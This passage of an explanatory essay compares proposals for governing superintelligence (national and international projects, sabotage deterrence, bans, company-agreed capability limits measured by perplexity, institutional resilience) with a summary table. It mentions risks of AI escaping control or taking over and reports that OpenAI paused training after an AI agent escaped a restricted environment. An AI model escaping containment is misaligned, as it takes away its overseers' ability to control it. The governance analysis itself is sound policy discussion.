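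Forethought suggests some compromises. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then give private companies models nearly as good as its best to adapt and sell. Or several companies could build their own models but need a central body's permission to train a much stronger one. The leading company might also have to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best, which would limit how far ahead it could get.

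These are sensible ideas, and any of them would be better than an unregulated monopoly, but each still relies on somebody at the centre. The central project would have the strongest model before anyone else, and the body that gave permission could favour a company that pleased the president. Selling models to rivals also makes theft and misuse more likely, dangers that centralisation is meant to reduce.

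### An international body

Several governments together might be harder for one person to capture. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international agency that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. They wrote that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight" and that they did not yet know how to design it. Altman repeated the call in 2026, when he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for a body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

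An international inspectorate would leave the governments and companies that already had AI in control of it. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres and check whether anyone was training a forbidden model. Governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most secret sites. Inspections might slow a race to build more powerful AI, but they would do little to protect people whose own government was using permitted AI against them.

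The more ambitious idea is for governments to build AGI together. In January 2026 Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, a set of papers on how desirable such a project would be and what the best feasible version would look like. Forethought describes the papers as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

One precedent for shared ownership is Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted according to their shares, and the company representing the United States began with about 61%. That majority persuaded the Americans to join a system they could have built alone. Other countries gained influence later, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. The Soviet Union stayed out and started its own network.

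Intelsat took nine years to go from American control to a more equal division of power. If AI progressed as fast as many people in the industry expect, the project could finish its work while one country still held a majority. The other members would have to hope that country kept its promise to share power.

The members of an international body would also have to worry about where its computers were. Baruch thought a government that seized an atomic plant might need a year to make a bomb. A government that seized a data centre already running a superintelligence might be able to use the superintelligence that day. The members could encrypt the model so that starting it required keys from several governments. But a few members could then block its use in an emergency, and a host government that seized a running copy might not need the keys.

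A joint project that got far ahead of everyone else would also be a world government in practice. At first its members could restrain one another, which is an advantage over a national project. But if its director or largest member gained control, no outside power would be strong enough to help the other members. Bryan Caplan feared that a world government might start out democratic and later turn totalitarian, and obedient AI would make that easier. The safest version would let members keep their own capable AI and armed forces, but they could then leave and restart the race.

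### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to stop any rival that seems about to dominate the world, first by spying on its AI projects, then by secretly corrupting its training runs, and finally by attacking its data centres with computer viruses or missiles. Because every state would know this, they argue, none would make a bid for dominance, even if states did not trust one another. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

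Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge for an attack that everyone can see. Under this plan, a government would have to strike before anything terrible had happened, based on what its spies told it about a rival's computers. It might start a war over ordinary research if it struck too early, but if it waited too long, the rival's AI might already be able to defend itself. Each government would also have a reason to hide its progress, which would make it harder for the other to judge when to strike.

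Rendall and colleagues list several critics of mutual sabotage, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued that it probably won't work. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They acknowledge that governments might take the risk if a rival's AI was plainly improving itself very fast, since President Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Deterrence would then be most likely to lead to war when it mattered most.

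The threat of sabotage would also do very little to protect citizens from their own government. A president could keep his AI too weak to alarm Beijing and still use it to replace officials who might refuse his orders. Foreign attacks on American data centres would give him a good excuse for secrecy and emergency powers.

### Not building it yet

Some people would prefer that nobody had this technology for now. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to ban AI that combines high intelligence, wide generality and the ability to act on its own, while allowing tools that have only one or two of these traits. The ban would allow a medical program that found tumours better than any doctor, but not a system that could run a hospital, a bank and an army without human help. Aguirre would enforce it partly by capping the computing power that anyone could use to train or run a model.

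A ban that worked would prevent both an AI takeover and a dictatorship based on superintelligence. No arrangement for building superintelligence can guarantee that. Amodei objects that delay would lead to avoidable deaths or leave AI to authoritarian governments. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who supports a ban despite the harm to patients still has to explain how to stop a government from violating it.

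Rendall and colleagues are sympathetic to restraint but think a ban would get harder to enforce over time, because better algorithms would let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. If the number of chips needed to train a given model halved each year, a system that first took 10,000 chips would take about ten after a decade. Inspectors would start with a few huge data centres and end up searching offices and homes, so a ban meant to prevent tyranny could gradually create surveillance that would be useful to a tyrant.

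The governments enforcing a ban could also cheat. One of them might police everyone else's computers while keeping a secret military project, which would have no competitors because of the ban. So a ban would need foreign inspectors with access to armies and intelligence agencies, and few governments have ever granted such access.

Rendall and his co-authors more modestly recommend that the United States stop trying to win a race that China may not have joined. They warn that the United States could lose, the rivalry could cause a war, or the AI could escape human control. They want the two countries to work together on safety, and they want the United States to share its safety research even if China gives nothing back. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if no rogue Soviet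 officer could launch a missile, just as they would be safer if no Chinese laboratory lost control of its AI.

Sharing this research would be easier than a ban and could begin at once. It would reduce the danger of an AI takeover, but it would also help both governments make their AI obedient, giving them a more reliable tool to use against their own people.

### Limits the companies would set

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that the leading companies keep building AI but agree on limits to how far it can get ahead of people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable themselves. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI says it paused training and tests of its strongest models in September,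 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". Shared limits would spread the burden of such pauses among all the companies.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually came next, over N pieces, its loss is

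L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right answer a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a score that companies promised not to go below.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model only after the first stage of its training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models that way,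 much as carmakers responded to taxes on engine size by fitting turbochargers to small engines.

Even with a better measure, the companies would still be enforcing the limits on themselves. Constantin notes that the proposal did not specify the first limit, anyone to check that companies obeyed it, or any penalty for breaking it. A strict version might also be illegal, because American antitrust law often forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains the proposal, itself argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The companies would probably need a law that allowed them to cooperate on safety and let outsiders check their agreements.

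Limits on how far AI exceeds people address the fear of a decisive lead, which most safety tests do not cover. They would not be enough to prevent a coup, because a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of a system no cleverer than a person, and those copies could replace a government's officials without breaking the limit.

### Making institutions stronger

All these plans assume that whoever has the best AI will soon have enormous power. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less sure of this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They want governments to reform their institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

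Guarding against a dictator this way would mean paper ballots that no software can alter, courts with enough staff to rule within days, and officials who keep the right to refuse an illegal order. It would also mean keeping people in some jobs that AI could do more cheaply. These measures don't require agreement on when superintelligence will arrive, and they would be worth taking even if it never did.

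Institutions might adapt too slowly, especially if the president responsible for reforming them would prefer fewer checks on presidential power. Resilience also offers little protection if one controller suddenly gains a decisive lead. It works best alongside measures that slow the technology down or spread it among several owners, so that courts and voters have time to act.

| Arrangement | Who holds control | Main check on them | Danger of racing or accidents | Danger of capture |
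|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | A president and the project's leaders | Courts, Congress and rules that the government can change | Less racing at home, perhaps more with China | Very high, since one takeover is enough |
| Several companies under public law | Company leaders, within limits set by regulators | Rival companies, outside testers and courts | High, because delay costs sales | Lower from a chief executive, still high from a president |
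| International inspectorate | The same governments and companies as before | Foreign inspectors | Lower if inspectors can see everything | Little protection against a country's own government |
| Joint international project | A council of member governments | The members' votes, and any AI and armies they keep | Low among members, high if a major power stays out | Harder at first, but a captured project could rule the world |
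| Threats of sabotage | Each government separately | Fear of attack by a rival | May slow a race or start a war | Almost no protection at home |
| A ban for now | The governments that enforce it | Foreign inspectors, if governments admit them | Lowest while the ban holds | Low at first, but rises with surveillance and secret projects |
| Limits agreed by companies | The companies | Publicity, unless a law adds more | Lower if everyone complies | Smaller lead for any one controller, but many obedient copies |
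| Stronger institutions | Whoever builds the AI | Courts, voters and officials who can refuse | Little direct effect | Lower if the institutions adapt in time |
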